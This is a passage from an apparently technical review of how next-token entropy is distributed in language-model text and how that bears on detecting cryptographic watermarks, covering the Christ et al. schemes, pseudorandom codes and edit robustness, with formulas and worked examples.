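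The distribution looks broader when a model reads ordinary web pages. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports a wide range of entropies for Llama 3.1 8B, with a noticeable number above 5. The model, the subject and the writer all differ between this case and the reasoning text, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them makes reasoning text so predictable.

Training a model to reason doesn't seem to create the pattern. Wang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning, then measured the entropy of both versions at each position in the trained model's responses. About 87 percent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy for one version were also in the top fifth for the other. If the two rankings were unrelated, the overlap would be about 20 percent.

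Many studies define "high entropy" by rank, such as the top fifth of tokens, so even a text with almost no entropy has some "high-entropy" tokens. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each response because absolute values shift with the difficulty of the problem and fall as training makes the model more confident. That is sensible for training, but anyone hiding data needs the absolute values. So does anyone testing reading (e), that a fixed share of tokens in every long window each carry some minimum amount of entropy.

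### Why some tokens are forced and others are open

Some of the unevenness comes from how software divides words into tokens. A tokenizer might split "photosynthesis" into "photos", "ynth" and "esis". Several words are possible before the first piece, but after "photosynth" hardly anything except "esis" or "etic" can follow. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the pieces of words split into two, three or four tokens, using five models on mathematics and science questions. On average, the models were more certain of the later pieces than of the first, by every measure of certainty in the study.

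Grammar and habit also make some words predictable from the words before them. The "of" after "on top" adds almost no information because English has few alternatives. *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (2023) attributes sharp swings in entropy to such fixed combinations, along with function words, abbreviations, punctuation and words made of several tokens.

Models also have stock phrases. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) examined 22.9 million tokens of reasoning by QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model. Tokens that continued a recurring phrase averaged 0.26 bits less entropy than tokens outside such phrases. When a second model scored the same text, the averages were 1.36 bits for tokens continuing a phrase and 1.98 for those outside, a difference of 0.62. The second model's entropies were higher for every type of token, so scoring a text with a different model can overestimate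 the original model's entropy.

Copying can produce much longer stretches of predictable tokens. Once a model has started to quote a law or repeat a long name from the prompt, the source determines nearly every token until the quotation or name ends. A longer context contains more text to copy and more patterns to continue. This is consistent with Scheibner and colleagues' finding that the share of nearly certain tokens in human text grew as context increased. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, that growth accounted for about half of the fall in average entropy, and a slow decline in entropy at the other tokens accounted for the rest.

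Entropy is high where none of these constraints applies, such as at the start of many sentences or at a choice of what to do next. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because", "suppose" and "assume". The tokens with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas. *HTPO* (2026) repeated the test with the same model on other problems, and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) repeated it on more than a million tokens. Both found much the same kinds of tokens at the high and low ends.

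Entropy is a property of each position in the text, so the words in these lists don't have fixed levels of it. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) found formula fragments such as "frac", "sqrt" and "begin" among the uncertain tokens. A fragment that opens a formula can be hard to predict even though most of what follows is easy to predict.

Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forks" because they often determine which line of reasoning the model takes. Most of these tokens probably have a much smaller effect. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that tokens that set out a plan made up less than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens. Many of the others only changed the phrasing or the details of a calculation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where "company" and "company's" were both likely next tokens.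 A bit of entropy is equally useful for hiding data whether or not the choice changes the meaning.

Raising the temperature at low-entropy tokens would create more choice there, but it could also make the model write nonsense. These tokens often have low entropy for a good reason, such as a word having only one correct spelling. Wang and colleagues tried different temperatures for tokens above and below their entropy threshold of 0.672. Raising the temperature of the high-entropy tokens gave much better scores on the AIME problems than raising that of the low-entropy tokens.

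### Stories, answers, mathematics and code

The number of forced tokens depends on the type of text. Zhou and colleagues found that all five models predicted digits, mathematical symbols and formatting with more certainty than ordinary words. A response full of equations therefore tends to have lower average entropy than one in prose, even if the entropy of its ordinary words is the same.

Several partial comparisons suggest that per-token entropy is higher in open-ended writing than in factual answers, mathematics and code, but no single study here gives comparable figures for all four. In the post-training experiments described earlier, stories averaged about 1.1 bits per token and science and mathematics questions less than 0.4, though in separate tests and at different temperatures. *WaterMod* (2025) used one small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, for three tasks, and average entropy was lower for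 school mathematics and Python programming than for continuing a web page.

Code can have even lower entropy. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) gives average entropies for two models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, writing routines for graphics chips. For one of the seven routines, the averages ranged from 0.054 to 0.243, depending on the model and the programming language. Even if these figures are in nats, 100 tokens of such code would carry only about 8 to 35 bits. For all seven routines, both models had higher entropy in TVM IR, a specialised notation, than in the widely used CUDA.

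Entropy is also unevenly spread within code. *EARL* (2025) analysed more than 210,000 tokens of Verilog, a language for designing circuits. The lowest-entropy tokens were almost all fixed grammar, such as headers and lists of connections. The highest-entropy tokens were at choices about control and timing, such as which signal triggers an action. The keyword "begin" could have very low or very high entropy, depending on context.

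Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) point out in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* that translations, summaries and factual answers also leave less freedom than open-ended writing. They distinguish between these tasks because a sentence usually has several good translations, while a factual question may have only one good answer. But the choice among translations may be settled by very few tokens. If a sentence has four equally likely translations that start with different words, the first token carries 2 bits of entropy and the later ones carry none.

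If the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, the sum of next-token entropies along a sampled text, averaged over all possible texts, equals the entropy of the whole response. This follows from the chain rule. Le and colleagues argue that the sum along one text tends to underestimate the choice available, because it leaves out the texts the model could have written instead. Their claim can hold for most individual texts, though not on average. If nine translations in ten open with a word that fixes everything after it, and the tenth opens with one that leaves many options, most samples will show less entropy than the average.

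### Scattered tokens and long runs

The distribution of entropies doesn't depend on the order of the tokens, but reading (d), that every long enough window holds some minimum amount, does. Consider two invented series of 20 tokens, each with four tokens that carry 4 bits and sixteen that carry none:

| | Scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Bits at each token | 0 0 0 0 4 0 0 0 0 4 0 0 0 0 4 0 0 0 0 4 | 4 4 4 4 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
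| Mean (bits) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Average squared change between neighbours | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Least in any window of five tokens (bits) | 4 | 0 |

Every window of five tokens in the scattered series contains 4 bits, while most windows in the clustered series contain 0 bits. Both series have the same mean and variance, and the clustered one is more even by the local measure (the average squared change from one token to the next).

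If one token in five were open and these tokens fell at random, long windows with no open tokens would be rare. The chance that 20 tokens in a row are forced would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent, and for 100 tokens it would be about 2 in 10 billion. A single long quotation can break this pattern by adding a long run of forced tokens.

Indirect evidence suggests that predictable tokens cluster. In *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024) used Google's PaLM 2 to calculate the surprisal of each of the first 2,000 tokens in long human documents. They then estimated the Hurst parameter, H, which describes how strongly the values in a series depend on earlier ones over long distances. If surprisals vary independently around their mean, H is 0.5. If H is above 0.5, surprisal tends to stay above or below its mean for long stretches.

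H also determines how quickly these variations average out. The standard deviation of a window's average surprisal shrinks roughly as the window's length to the power H − 1:

| Text | H | Spread left after making the window four times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mathematics questions | 0.50 | 50% |
| Biomedical papers | 0.65 | 62% |
| All types together | 0.70 | 66% |
| Wikipedia | 0.74 | 70% |
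| Code from GitHub | 0.79 | 75% |

Longer windows therefore help less with clustering in code than in most other text, and code also has low average entropy. However, a gradual change in surprisal along a document can also raise an estimate of H. These figures show that surprisal in human text has long stretches of high and low values, but they don't show how often a window has almost no entropy.

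Clustering may be stronger in model-written text. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, generated more than 240,000 articles with three models and compared 400-token excerpts with human texts from the same sources. H was generally higher for the models' text. The larger base models came closer to the human values at a temperature of 1, while instruction-tuned models had higher values at lower temperatures. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner warn that estimates from such short excerpts are less accurate, but the comparison is fair in that both kinds of text were the same length.

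Surprisal seems to vary more from one token to the next in machine text than in human text. Chen and Khisti (2025), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, sorted surprisals into a few levels and counted the transitions between them. Machine text was more likely than human text to go straight from a highly surprising token to a very predictable one, and from a predictable token to a highly surprising one.

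Both results can be true of the same text. Surprisal could alternate between 0 and 4 bits on one page and between 0 and 1 bit on the next, so that neighbouring tokens differ sharply and the first page still has a higher average than the second. Chen and Khisti also found that once the level of the previous token is known, the level of the one before it adds less than 0.01 bits of information about the next. Clustering over hundreds of tokens is therefore probably the sum of many weak dependencies, which is hard to detect by comparing neighbouring tokens.

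### Is machine text more even than human text?

Several programs for detecting machine-written text rely on how surprisal varies. *GPT-who* (2023) is an early one based on information density. DivEye, the detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), uses statistics of surprisal across a whole text. In that paper's measurements, surprisal is more spread out in human text than in machine-written text and reaches extreme values more often.

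*Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) offers an explanation. It divides tokens into a likely group (the head) and an unlikely group (the tail). One way to define the tail is as everything that top-p sampling at 0.9 would discard. Human text contains tail tokens more often than machine text does. If a share γ of tokens comes from the tail, the variance of surprisal is

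(1 − γ) × v_head + γ × v_tail + γ(1 − γ) × (m_tail − m_head)²

where v is the variance within each group and m is its mean. Suppose that head tokens have a mean of 1.5 bits and a variance of 2, and tail tokens have a mean of 9.5 bits and a variance of 4. If 10 percent of the tokens in human text and 4 percent in machine text come from the tail, the variances are about 8.0 and 4.5. Nearly all of the difference comes from the last term, which reflects the distance between the two groups.

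The machine text in this example is more even only because it has fewer very surprising tokens. Its likely tokens are exactly as predictable as those in the human text, and its average surprisal is lower, at 1.8 bits instead of 2.3. Having fewer very surprising tokens makes a text score as more even, but it doesn't raise the entropy in stretches where it was already low.

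## What an undetectable watermark needs: total entropy that outgrows the square root of length

Some watermarks work even when entropy is spread very unevenly across a text. Christ and colleagues' 2023 scheme adds up evidence over the whole text, so a few very surprising tokens can provide as much evidence as many slightly surprising ones. The text's total surprisal only has to exceed a certain multiple of the square root of its length.

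The scheme is undetectable, which means nobody without the secret key can efficiently tell the watermarked model from the original, even by choosing prompts and comparing the responses. This rules out the simplest kind of watermark, which makes certain tokens more likely, because anyone who collected enough responses would notice that those tokens had become more common.

### Replacing the sampler's random numbers

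The scheme works on binary symbols, so the software first gives each token a code of zeros and ones. For GPT-4, each code has 17 symbols. The probabilities of the symbols follow from those of the tokens. Suppose only four tokens can come next:

| Token | the | land | us | its |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Code | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |

The first symbol is 0 with probability 3/4, and after a 0 the second symbol is 1 with probability 1/3, so "land" still has probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. Its two symbols have surprisals of 0.415 and 1.585 bits, which add up to the token's 2 bits. Recoding makes the text longer but leaves its total surprisal unchanged.

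Ordinary software can choose a symbol by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1. If the symbol should be 1 with probability p, the software writes 1 when u is at most p, and 0 otherwise. The watermarked version does the same, but gets u from a pseudorandom function, a keyed formula whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The symbol is still 1 with probability p, but someone with the key can recompute each u and check whether the text follows it.

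If u depended only on the key and the symbol's position, the same prompt would always produce the same response. To avoid this, the software writes the opening of each response with true randomness and keeps a running total of its surprisal. When the total reaches λ bits, the opening becomes a label for that response, and each later u depends on the key, the label and the position. The security parameter, λ, sets the key length and how small the chance of failure must be. Any such opening has a probability of at most 2^(−λ), so two responses almost never share a label. The detector doesn't know where the opening ends, so it tries every possible place.

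### A score for how well the text fits the key

The detector gives each symbol x a score:

s(x, u) = ln(1/u) if x = 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) if x = 0

Suppose the two random numbers in the example are 0.6 and 0.2. The first is above 1/4, so the software writes 0, which scores ln(1/0.4) = 0.92. The second is below 1/3, so it writes 1, which scores ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. The result is "land". The detector can compute both scores without knowing the prompt or the model's probabilities.

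If the text has nothing to do with the key, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the symbol is. The mean score is then

∫₀¹ ln(1/u) du = 1

In watermarked text, the symbol is 1 exactly when u is at most p, so a 1 tends to come with a small u and a 0 with a large one. Both raise the score. Its mean is

∫₀ᵖ ln(1/u) du + ∫ₚ¹ ln(1/(1 − u)) du = (p − p ln p) + ((1 − p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)) = 1 + ln 2 × H(p)

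where H(p) is the symbol's entropy in bits. A symbol that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 adds an average of 0.69 to the score of unrelated text. One with a 99 percent chance of being 1 adds 0.056, and a forced symbol adds nothing. Over a whole response, the expected excess is ln 2 times the response's entropy.

The link between entropy and signal doesn't depend on binary codes. *TRACE* (2026) describes a watermark for AI agents that hides a signal in the actions they choose. The paper proves that a choice's expected score is at least 1 plus half the choice's entropy. It also proves that a fully determined choice gives no signal under any watermark that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

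### Why the requirement grows with the square root of length

The total score of unrelated text varies by chance. Each symbol's score has a variance of 1 (Kordi Boroujeny, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models*). Because the scores are independent, the total for L symbols has a standard deviation of √L around a mean of L. For 10,000 symbols, the mean is 10,000 and the standard deviation is 100.

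Christ and colleagues' detector reports a watermark when the total exceeds

L + λ√L

which is λ standard deviations above the mean for unrelated text. If a watermarked text carries S bits of surprisal, its expected excess is ln 2 × S, so on average it passes the threshold when

S > λ√L / ln 2, or about 1.44 × λ√L

With λ = 20, a text of 10,000 symbols needs about 2,900 bits of surprisal and a text of a million symbols needs about 29,000. A text 100 times as long needs only ten times the surprisal, so the required average falls from 0.29 bits per symbol to 0.029. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) point out in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* that the scheme can work even if entropy per token shrinks towards zero as texts get longer, as long as a large enough block of the text stays unedited.

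### Why the condition is about the text actually written

The expected excess depends on entropy, but surprisal determines how an individual text will score. Suppose the software has written a 1 that had probability p. Then u must lie between 0 and p, so it equals p times a new random number v between 0 and 1. The score is

ln(1/u) = ln(1/p) + ln(1/v)

The first term is the symbol's surprisal in bits, multiplied by ln 2. The second has the same distribution as a score in unrelated text. The same argument works when the symbol is 0. After the opening, the total score of a watermarked text is therefore ln 2 times its surprisal, plus a random amount distributed like the total score of unrelated text of the same length.

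The model's average entropy can't replace surprisal in this guarantee. The model from the first section gives an empty response 99 times in 100 and a string of random digits otherwise. Longer strings could raise its entropy without limit, but a detector can't flag the empty response as watermarked without flagging every empty text. Christ and colleagues prove that an undetectable watermark with a negligible false-alarm rate can mark at most about 1 percent of this model's responses.

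Their main guarantee, called completeness, is that the detector almost never misses a response with

S ≥ (4/ln 2) × λ√L, or about 5.8 × λ√L

This is four times the surprisal at which the average score reaches the threshold. The opening can use up to 2λ bits, never more than half the requirement. A single symbol with more than λ bits could break this limit, but its probability is below 2^(−λ). The remaining half raises the expected score by 2λ√L, twice the increase needed to reach the threshold. The detector then misses the watermark only if chance lowers the score by about λ standard deviations, which has probability at most e^(−λ²/2).

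### Finding the watermark in an excerpt

A second version of the scheme allows for readers who copy only part of a response. The software divides the response into blocks, ending each block once its ℓ symbols carry (2/ln 2) × λ√ℓ bits. Each block serves as the label for the next. The detector tries every possible label in an excerpt and every stretch of text after it.

Christ and colleagues call the resulting guarantee substring completeness. It requires the excerpt to have

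S ≥ (8/ln 2) × λ√L, or about 11.5 × λ√L

where S and L now refer to the excerpt alone. The constant is twice as large because the excerpt may start in the middle of a block. The detector can't use that partial block and needs the next one as a label, so only what follows provides a signal.

With this version, clustered surprisal can make the watermark easier to detect. If all the surprisal of a long response falls within a tenth of its length, the detector can find the watermark in that tenth alone, where the requirement is lower by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

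However, the 2023 proof assumes that blocks are never longer than the excerpt, which can be false after a very long forced passage. For example, with λ = 20, a response could have 2 million forced symbols followed by 60,000 symbols that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The last 60,000 symbols carry 60,000 bits, more than the roughly 56,500 that the theorem requires of an excerpt that long. But the software counts the forced symbols as part of the first block, which then needs about 82,800 bits to end. The response ends before the block does, so it contains no watermark. Such a response would be very unusual, and a different rule for ending blocks might solve the problem. The guarantee for whole responses isn't affected.

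Both guarantees concern one response to one prompt. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) point out that even ordinary users send several prompts and adjust them as they go. They prove that the scheme still works on text taken from such a conversation.

### Low entropy affects only detection

The scheme's other two guarantees hold for any text. If a response never reaches λ bits of surprisal, the software never uses the key, and the response is an ordinary sample from the model. If it does reach λ bits, the later symbols depend on a label that has almost certainly never occurred before, so their random numbers look freshly drawn. Low entropy therefore can't reveal the watermark. This relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that pseudorandom functions are secure against attackers with limited computing power, since someone with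 unlimited power could try every possible key.

False alarms also don't depend on entropy. A symbol's mean score in unrelated text is 1, even if the text is a page of zeros. Repetition doesn't cause extra false alarms either, because each position has its own random number. Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues compute the random numbers from the preceding symbols instead of the position, so that deleting one word doesn't ruin the rest of the watermark. Their detector has to count each repeated passage only once, because it would produce the same random numbers each time.

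The detector misses texts with too little surprisal, and any undetectable scheme will miss some texts this way. Suppose a model answers a question with "Paris." nine times in ten. The detector can't routinely report a watermark in that answer, because many people write it without the model's help. To mark more than a few responses, the watermarking software would have to make the model give other answers more often, and anyone who asked the question enough times would notice.

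The general proof works by counting. A response with t bits of surprisal or fewer has a probability of at least 2^(−t), so there can be at most 2^t such responses. Someone who sends the prompt somewhat more than 2^t times can estimate how often each one occurs. If the detector finds watermarks in a noticeable share of these responses from the watermarked model, it must still find almost none in those from the original model, because they are independent of the key. The two models must therefore produce some of these responses at different rates, and the sender can detect the difference from the estimates. This is feasible at 10 bits, where there are at most 1,024 such responses, but not at 100 bits, where there could be more than 10³⁰.

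### How many tokens this takes

To turn the threshold into a number of tokens, suppose each token has 17 symbols and carries an average of h bits. A text of T tokens then has L = 17T symbols and S = hT bits. Ignoring the small amount of surprisal in the opening, the average score reaches the threshold when

ln 2 × hT = λ√(17T), so T = 17λ² / (h² × (ln 2)²), or about 35λ²/h²

At that length the detector has roughly an even chance of finding the watermark. The two completeness guarantees require four and eight times as much surprisal for a given length, which means 16 and 64 times as many tokens. For λ = 20:

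| Average surprisal per token | Average score reaches the threshold | Guarantee for a whole response | Guarantee for an excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 3,500 tokens | 57,000 | 226,000 |
| 1 bit | 14,000 tokens | 226,000 | 906,000 |
| 1/4 bit | 226,000 tokens | 3.6 million | 14.5 million |

Halving the surprisal per token quadruples the required length. The quarter-bit row is relevant to current models because the post-trained models described earlier often averaged less than 0.4 bits per token on science and mathematics questions. Few responses are close to the 226,000 tokens that row requires.

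These lengths follow from the threshold in the proof and don't describe deployed watermarks. The proof uses λ for the key length, the surprisal of the opening and the threshold, but the three could differ. A 20-bit key would be too short, since an attacker could try all of its million or so values, but a threshold of 20 standard deviations is far stricter than most uses require. Setting all three to 128, a common key length, would raise the 14,000 tokens to about 580,000. A developer could instead combine a long key with a threshold of a few standard deviations, adjusted for the number of openings the detector tries.

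Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues give an approximate formula for the text length needed at ordinary error rates, for a version of the scheme without the random opening. For a detector that flags 2 percent of unrelated texts and finds half of the watermarked ones, the formula gives about 230 tokens at 1 bit of entropy per token. The required length still grows as 1/h², where h is the entropy per token.

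Measurements are similar. *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compares several watermarks on Llama 2 7B Chat, also with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. At a temperature of 1, detecting the binary scheme took 386 tokens on average. At temperatures of 0.7 and 0.3, the detector missed the watermark in more than half of the texts. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so no watermark that preserves the probabilities can work. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) nevertheless describes Christ and colleagues' scheme as lacking experimental validation, and adds that slow generation may make it hard to use.

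Much of the length comes from the binary codes. Each token contributes chance variation from 17 symbols, even if only one of them was uncertain. Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues calculate that this multiplies the number of tokens needed by about 17. The increase looks smaller in Huang and colleagues' comparison, where a scheme that works on whole tokens needed 93 tokens and the binary scheme needed 386. Christ and colleagues suggest shorter codes for common tokens. If the average code had ten symbols, the lengths in the table would fall by about 40 percent.

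### How much the spread matters

For a given length and total surprisal, the spread of surprisal after the opening has no effect on the score's distribution. The table shows how many tokens a response needs before its average score reaches the threshold, for λ = 20 and several invented patterns:

| Surprisal along the response | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 2 bits at every token | 3,540 |
| 10 bits at one token in five, none at the others | 3,540 |
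| 4 bits per token in the first half, none in the second | 3,540 |
| None in the first half, 4 bits per token in the second | 1,770 |
| 4/√n + 2 bits at token n | 3,080 |
| 4/√n bits at token n | never enough |

The fourth pattern needs fewer tokens because the opening can't end until it has λ bits of entropy. The opening therefore includes the whole forced half, and the detector scores only the tokens that follow.

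The last two rows use the formula from the first section for falling entropy, with and without a floor. With a floor of 2 bits, the decline doesn't hinder detection, and the extra surprisal at the start makes the response detectable slightly sooner. Without a floor, the total after n tokens is about 8√n bits, while the threshold is about 119√n. Both grow with the square root of the length, so the total stays below the threshold however long the response is.

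For long texts, this guarantee holds if total surprisal grows faster than the square root of length. Reading (c), that total surprisal grows in proportion to length, is therefore enough, but none of the five readings of "roughly constant" has to hold in full. The average surprisal doesn't have to be the same at every position, and surprisal doesn't have to be spread evenly within a text.

Because only the total entropy matters, a detector can also combine several texts that are too short on their own. *TRACE* does this with records of agents' actions. In one of its two test environments, a task provided only about 1.4 useful choices, so the detector had to pool many tasks. In the other, a task provided 23 to 25, and the combined signal was about 20 times as strong.

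### Does it have to be the square root?

The counting argument sets a minimum that doesn't grow with length, so the square root might be avoidable. Christ and colleagues describe a simpler scheme that needs only 6λ bits of entropy, however long the response is. The software generates whole responses until a keyed function of one gives b zeros, and the detector checks for those zeros. An unrelated text passes the check with probability 2^(−b), but the software has to generate about 2^b responses for each one it delivers. A false-alarm rate of one in a million would therefore take about a million attempts per response. Christ and colleagues leave open whether an efficient scheme with a negligible false-alarm rate could also avoid the square root.

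Statistical results suggest that watermarks could work with less entropy. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) considers watermarks that choose one token at a time without changing the probabilities. It proves that if the rates of false alarms and missed watermarks are both at most δ, the expected total entropy must be at least ln(1/(4δ)) nats. For δ = one in a million, that is about 18 bits, whatever the length of the text. Huang and colleagues found that when every token is an independent draw from the same probabilities, the best possible watermark needs a number of tokens proportional to ln(1/h)/h, which is much smaller than 1/h² when h is small.

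Lattimore gets close to this by changing the score used in a watermark invented by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which works on whole tokens. The usual score is ln(1/(1 − V)), where V is the random number attached to the chosen token. Lattimore replaces it with roughly 1/√(1 − V), up to a maximum, which gives much more weight to values of V very close to 1. Such values are typical when the software picks an unlikely token.

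With this score, the number of tokens needed for detection does depend on how the entropy is spread. Suppose every token has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being an unlikely alternative, for an average entropy of 0.0114 bits. Leaving out constants and logarithms, detection takes about 1,000 tokens. It takes about 7,700 if the same average comes from fair coin flips at 1.14 percent of the tokens, with all the others forced. The forced tokens add chance variation, and the detector can't identify them. Lattimore proves that no detector without access to the model can do much better in cases like the second. A rough classifier that recognised forced tokens would remove most of the disadvantage.

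Evenly spread entropy can therefore make detection easier, though Christ and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require it. So far the advantage is theoretical. In Lattimore's brief tests, the new score did better than Aaronson's on artificial examples with constant low entropy but slightly worse on real text.

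## What an edit-resistant watermark needs: enough tokens with entropy

Christ and colleagues' 2023 scheme fails when someone edits the text, because the detector needs an unaltered label to recompute the random numbers used after it. At 1 bit per token, a 128-bit label takes up about 128 tokens. If someone replaces 5 percent of the tokens at random, the chance that all 128 stay unchanged is about 0.14 percent.

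Golowich and Moitra (2024) argue in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* that a watermark should survive edits to a fixed percentage of the text, however long it is. Swapping 5 percent of the words for synonyms takes little effort, and an honest editor may change just as much.

Total surprisal alone can't make a watermark resistant to edits. In the form letter from the first section, one token in 1,000 carries all the surprisal. A long enough text of this kind meets the square-root requirement, but anyone can remove all its surprisal by overwriting those tokens, which make up 0.1 percent of the text. For a watermark to survive edits, a constant share of the tokens must carry some entropy, as in reading (e).

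### Codes that look random

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so a reader can recover it after some symbols have changed. The simplest kind repeats each bit, so 010 becomes 000111000, and a majority vote within each group of three corrects a single error. But if software used such a code to choose tokens, anyone could spot the pattern.

Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes to avoid this. No efficient test can tell the codewords from random strings without the key, but a decoder that has the key can recognise a codeword even after many errors. A watermark needs only one message, "a model wrote this", so the decoder outputs yes or no.

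Their codes use secret parity checks. Each check is a small set of positions at which a codeword contains an even number of ones. The encoder then flips some bits at random to hide the checks. More than half of the checks still hold in the noisy codeword, compared with about half in an unrelated string. Security depends on learning parity with noise (LPN) being hard, which implies that noisy codewords from a random code look random to any efficient algorithm. Christ and Gunn need either a strong form of this assumption or the ordinary form plus a second assumption, called planted XOR, that hidden checks are hard to find.

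If each bit is wrong with probability e, a check on t positions holds with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2e)ᵗ / 2

A parity check on three positions of the codeword still holds with a probability of 75.6 percent when 10 percent of the bits are wrong, and 50.4 percent when 40 percent are wrong. When half the bits are wrong, the codeword can't be told apart from a random string.

### Why a forced token acts as an error

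The software first turns tokens into binary symbols, as in the 2023 scheme, and then uses one codeword bit to steer each symbol. Suppose the model gives 1 a probability of 1/4. If the codeword bit is 0, the software writes 0. If the bit is 1, it writes 1 half the time. Codeword bits look like fair coin flips, so a 1 still appears with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The symbol matches the codeword bit three times in four. If p is the probability of a 1, the chance of a match is

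1/2 + min(p, 1 − p)

A symbol that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 always matches its codeword bit, and one with a 99 percent chance of being 1 matches 51 percent of the time. A forced symbol matches half the time, by chance. The detector can't skip the forced symbols, because it has no access to the prompt or the model's probabilities, so it treats them as codeword bits and half of them are wrong.

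Forced symbols do more damage here than in the 2023 scheme, because a check provides evidence only if all its positions are open. Suppose a share f of the symbols are fair coin flips and the rest are forced, and ignore the errors that the encoder adds. Then all three positions are open in a share f³ of three-position checks. For the number of checks that hold to exceed chance by one standard deviation, the detector needs about 1/f⁶ of them:

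| Share of open symbols | Wrong bits | Checks that hold | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 1/2 | 25% | 56% | 64 |
| 1/5 | 40% | 50.4% | 15,625 |
| 1/10 | 45% | 50.05% | 1 million |

A codeword has fewer independent checks than symbols, so the text has to be at least this long. Halving the share of open symbols multiplies the required length by 64, compared with 4 in the 2023 scheme. An attacker could find three-position checks by trying every combination. Christ and Gunn therefore let the number of positions per check grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length, which makes the required length rise even faster as the share of open symbols falls.

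### Surprisal in proportion to length

Christ and Gunn's guarantee applies to any window of L binary symbols that carries

S ≥ 4√ε × L + 2.8 × n

bits of surprisal, where n is the length of a codeword and ε is a positive constant that says how close to half the code's error rate can get. The second term allows for incomplete codewords at the ends of the window. The first means that surprisal must grow in proportion to length. The rate can be low, but it can't shrink towards zero as it can in the 2023 scheme.

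This is reading (d) with a stricter minimum, since it concerns the window's total. For binary symbols, though, a high total implies that the surprisal is somewhat spread out. A symbol with 10 bits of surprisal has a probability of 1/1,024, so such symbols add only about 0.01 bits to a position's average. Christ and Gunn prove that if a long window averages more than c bits of surprisal per symbol, the average almost always stays above c²/2 when each symbol's surprisal is capped at 1 bit. They use this to derive an error rate of at most 1/2 − c²/16.

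That limit is loose. At 1 bit per token and 17 symbols per token, c is about 0.059 and the limit is 49.98 percent. If one symbol in each token is a fair coin flip and the other 16 are forced, the actual error rate is 47.1 percent. Even at that rate, you would need about 24 million of the three-position checks in the table.

On a window that meets the condition, the watermark survives random flips of any constant share below half of the symbols. Golowich and Moitra note that a small change to the proof also covers a constant share of substitutions that an attacker chooses. But people edit words, and replacing one word can change many neighbouring symbols at once. Christ and Gunn acknowledge that this may make independent bit errors unrealistic, and suggest embedding only one bit in each token.

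### Deletions and the random-error assumption

Deleting a symbol shifts the later ones, so the parity checks cover the wrong positions. To cope with this, Christ and Gunn replace each codeword bit with a long random block in which that bit is in the majority. The detector divides the remaining text into equal blocks and takes the majority bit in each. The block boundaries will be slightly off, but most of the symbols in each block will still belong there.

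A random block of 10,001 bits typically has about 80 more of one symbol than of the other. Random errors fall on both symbols and only dilute this surplus. An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can erase it with about 40 changes, or 0.4 percent of the block. The method therefore works only if errors fall at random, including the errors caused by forced symbols. Christ and Gunn assume that in any window with enough surprisal, embedding flips each codeword bit independently and with the same probability. They explain that if each token carries one bit, this assumption roughly means that entropy is spread throughout the window and that few tokens repeat.

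The assumption is close to reading (b), that surprisal varies little within one text, because it requires the same error rate at every position. A text that alternates between open and forced tokens violates the assumption, even if its total entropy is high.

Mazor and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic because it would require uncorrelated tokens with consistently high entropy, and most natural language tends towards the opposite. Common phrases and the standard openings of responses have much lower entropy than the text around them. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, also call this model of errors "clearly unrealistic". The uneven token distributions described earlier support both criticisms.

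In the "emoji attack", an extreme case, someone asks the model to insert an emoji after every word, then deletes the emojis. This defeats detectors that need unbroken stretches of text. Christ and Gunn designed their deletion-resistant watermark partly to withstand a version with emojis in random places. But if the model has no choice about an emoji, the codeword bit at that position is wrong half the time, which is more often than at the words. Mazor and colleagues therefore exclude such prompts from the version of their theorem that relies on random errors.

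If the assumption is unrealistic, the proof doesn't cover ordinary text, but the watermark may still work there. The result about substitutions doesn't depend on the assumption.

### Arbitrary edits and very large vocabularies

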